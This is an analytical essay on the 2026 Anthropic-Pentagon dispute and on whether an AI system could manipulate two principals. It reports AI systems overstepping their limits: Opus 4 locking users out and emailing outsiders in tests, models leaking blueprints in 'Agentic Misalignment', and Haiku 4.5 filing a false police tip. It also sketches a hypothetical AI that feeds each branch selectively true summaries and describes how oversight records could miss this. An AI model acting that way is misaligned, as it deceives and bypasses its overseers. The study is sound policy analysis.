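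The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25 under the other statute. The majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One judge dissented, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic could make the government defend its reasons in court, using the Pentagon's emails as evidence. Admiral Denfeld had no way to do this when Truman removed him in 1949, and neither did the officers Trump dismissed without explanation.

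### What each side sought from Congress

The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" gave Anthropic a strong reason to go to Congress. If the military would accept only limits found in law, a company that wanted other limits needed Congress to enact them.

In an interview published by The Singju Post (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that Congress needed to set limits because AI was outpacing the law. He also told CBS News that he still wanted to work with the military if it respected Anthropic's "red lines" (*Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"*).

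Anthropic also spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The subjects it disclosed included defense procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy". In the second quarter it spent nearly $2 million, and its lobbyists met White House officials and lawmakers from both chambers of Congress, Axios reported in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Lobbying disclosures list subjects but not specific requests, so they do not show what wording Anthropic asked for.

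Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also supported Anthropic, filing a brief in the Washington case. Officers fighting Clinton's plan for gay service members had relied on retired colleagues too, but Anthropic's supporters addressed a court and signed their brief.

The administration asked Congress for much less. The supply chain statute required Hegseth to notify congressional committees and explain his reasons, and he sent them letters when he made the designation. The letters did not describe the milder measures he had considered, though the statute allows a designation only when no milder measure is reasonably available. The other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, depended on Congress more directly because the act was due to expire on September 30, as Axios noted in *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026).

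Senior senators first tried to calm the dispute. On the day of the deadline, the two Republicans and two Democrats who led the Senate's armed services committee and its defense appropriations subcommittee wrote privately to the Pentagon and Anthropic, urging them to settle, according to Briefly's *Top Senate defense leaders intervene in Pentagon-Anthropic AI dispute*. Wicker, the armed services chairman, was not committed to Anthropic. "There are other sources," he said in Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026).

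Democrats then drafted several bills, and in June Wicker's committee put much of their language into its defense bill for fiscal 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's text would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, along with ways for people to supervise and stop a weapon. It would forbid letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). But Liang finds its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic bills.

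This text would give Anthropic only part of what it wanted. The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons, while Anthropic had refused to let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare. The phrase about human judgment already appears in a Pentagon directive, which Trump ordered Hegseth on June 5 to update within 90 days. Enacting the phrase would still matter because a secretary cannot rewrite a law.

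The House version leaves far more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying the human commanders responsible for each use of force, according to *The NDAA*, a guide to AI provisions in the annual defense bill (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

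Anthropic was meanwhile seeking a law about its own models. In October Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The companies' outside evaluators would not need a license. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

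So Anthropic did use Congress against the president, mostly in the open. Unlike an officer who resists an order, it broke no duty, because it owed Trump no obedience. It is harder for legislators to decide how much to trust what the company tells them. Anthropic knew more than they did about what Claude could safely do, just as an admiral knows more than they do about ships. But its revenue and regulation were also at stake, and the leaked bill would have made it harder for the government to stop the company's products.

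### What an AI system would need

Anthropic's lobbyists are people who know what their employer wants from Congress. For an AI system to play the president and Congress against each other by itself, it would need three things:

- an aim of its own that neither branch had given it
- a separate channel to each branch
- some control over what each branch learned

Some of the channels already exist, since Anthropic and the government's purchasing agency announced an agreement in August 2025 to supply Claude to all three branches. But a copy of a model at the Pentagon does not automatically have access to another copy's answers to a congressional committee. The copies would need a communication link or a shared tendency from training to coordinate their answers.

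AI companies try to prevent the first condition with written rules about whom a model should obey. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principals: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but not strictly. For example, an operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Claude may refuse even Anthropic's requests if they are seriously unethical, but it must not lie to the people overseeing it or sabotage their work.

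OpenAI's *Model Spec* uses a stricter chain of command. In the late 2025 version, OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. The model is not supposed to pursue goals beyond those rules and instructions.

Both documents assign authority by a party's role in a particular product, so neither ranks the Pentagon against Congress. If the Pentagon built a readiness system and let committee staff use it, the Pentagon would be the operator or developer and the staff would be users, regardless of the two branches' constitutional powers. If the committee set up its own system, the committee's instructions would rank higher there. Anthropic's document covers only its general-access models, so specialized models may follow different rules.

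Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly the same rule against their models reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Anthropic thinks such reporting could in principle be justified in a severe case after other options had failed, but it does not yet trust Claude's judgment and tells Claude to basically rule it out for now. OpenAI lists whistleblowing among the things its models should not adopt as goals. Federal law protects a private who writes to a senator, but a model that did the same would break its developer's rules.

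### The nearest evidence

Models do not always follow these rules, and some have contacted outsiders on their own. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described tests in which the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. When it had access to a command line and instructions that encouraged it to take initiative, it frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. In one test it reported a company's planned fraud in a drug trial to federal regulators. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

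Opus 4's behavior resembled an officer's leak, but the outsiders were not its principals, and the testers had told it to be bold. It did not set one principal against another for its own benefit.

Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues (2025) created a sharper conflict in *Agentic Misalignment*. They gave models from several companies a goal, then had the fictional employer change its strategy and drop that goal. Another company that shared the goal asked for confidential military blueprints, and every model tested leaked them at least some of the time. This is the closest published experiment to an officer seeking a more sympathetic superior. But the researchers supplied the goal and the request, and the second company had no authority over the model.

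In *Control Illusion* (2025), Geng and colleagues gave six models conflicting instructions about such things as formatting from two legitimate sources, the system's designer and the user. The models often failed to put the designer first. These failures were poor obedience rather than strategy, because both instructions were in the same conversation and the models had no secret to keep from either side.

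The false police tip of July 2026 is even weaker evidence. Fortune reported in October that Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had submitted it to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed from its evaluations and internal use. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. Nothing known about the case suggests that the model submitted the tip to get the police to act against anyone it worked for. The tip itself is less worrying than Anthropic's delay in noticing what its model had told an outside authority.

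| Case | Aim of its own | Channel to a second principal | Different accounts for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 tests | Unclear, because its instructions urged initiative | No, it wrote to outsiders | Not shown |
| Blueprint experiments | No, researchers assigned it | No, the second company had no authority | Not shown |
| Conflicting instructions | No | Yes, but in one shared conversation | No |
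| Philadelphia police tip | None known | No, it used a public website | Not shown |

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to show the full pattern, in which a model pursues its own aim by telling two legitimate principals different things. Researchers could easily test for this by giving a model two supervisors with equal authority and separate channels, then checking whether its reports to each favored an outcome that neither had requested.

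### Two true summaries

Such a test would have to catch more than lies. Suppose the Army uses an AI system to report on the condition of its 30 brigades. In its summary for the Pentagon, the system reports that 24 brigades can deploy within two weeks, up from 21 last year. In its summary for a congressional committee, it reports that only 12 brigades have the spare parts for a month of fighting, down from 16.

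Both summaries are true. The secretary sees an improving Army and leaves the parts budget alone, while the committee sees a shortage and adds money. If the system's designers had trained it to keep stocks of parts high, it would have achieved that goal by giving each branch only the facts that helped.

The summaries may also differ for an innocent reason. The Pentagon may have asked how many brigades could leave soon, while the committee asked how long they could fight. Human staff routinely give different answers to different questions. A reader could not tell from the summaries alone whether the system was obedient or manipulative.

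A shared record would help if it let both branches see the underlying data, every question and every summary. It would serve much the same purpose as the rule that service chiefs inform the secretary before they approach Congress, but it would keep Congress informed too. The secretary would find out about the spare parts, and the committee would learn that more brigades could deploy. Either side could notice if the system gave them different figures for the same question or changed a figure later. Each could also ask the other's question, and if the answer changed with the person asking, the innocent explanation would look much weaker.

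The record would not reveal every problem. Suppose the war plan requires only 10 brigades to fight for a month, so 12 is enough. If the system left this out of both summaries, comparing them would not reveal the omission, and if the plan was also missing from the shared data, neither branch would know to ask about it. The record would also include any errors the brigades made when they counted their parts. And because it would show what the system wrote but not why, people would still have to infer the system's aim from a pattern over many reports.

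Secrecy makes this harder. A secretary's questions can reveal what operations the president is considering, so an administration would resist showing them to a committee. The two branches could share only the data and finished summaries, but the committee would then lose its best evidence for deciding whether a difference was innocent.

Existing and proposed laws would only partly cover such a system. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system with fewer than 500 users a year does not count as major. A readiness tool for a few senior staff could therefore be exempt. The Senate committee's bill would require autonomous weapons to record how they select targets and would create a central file of AI failures and unintended behavior. But if a system wrote two different summaries that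 were both accurate, someone who read only one would see no sign of a failure.
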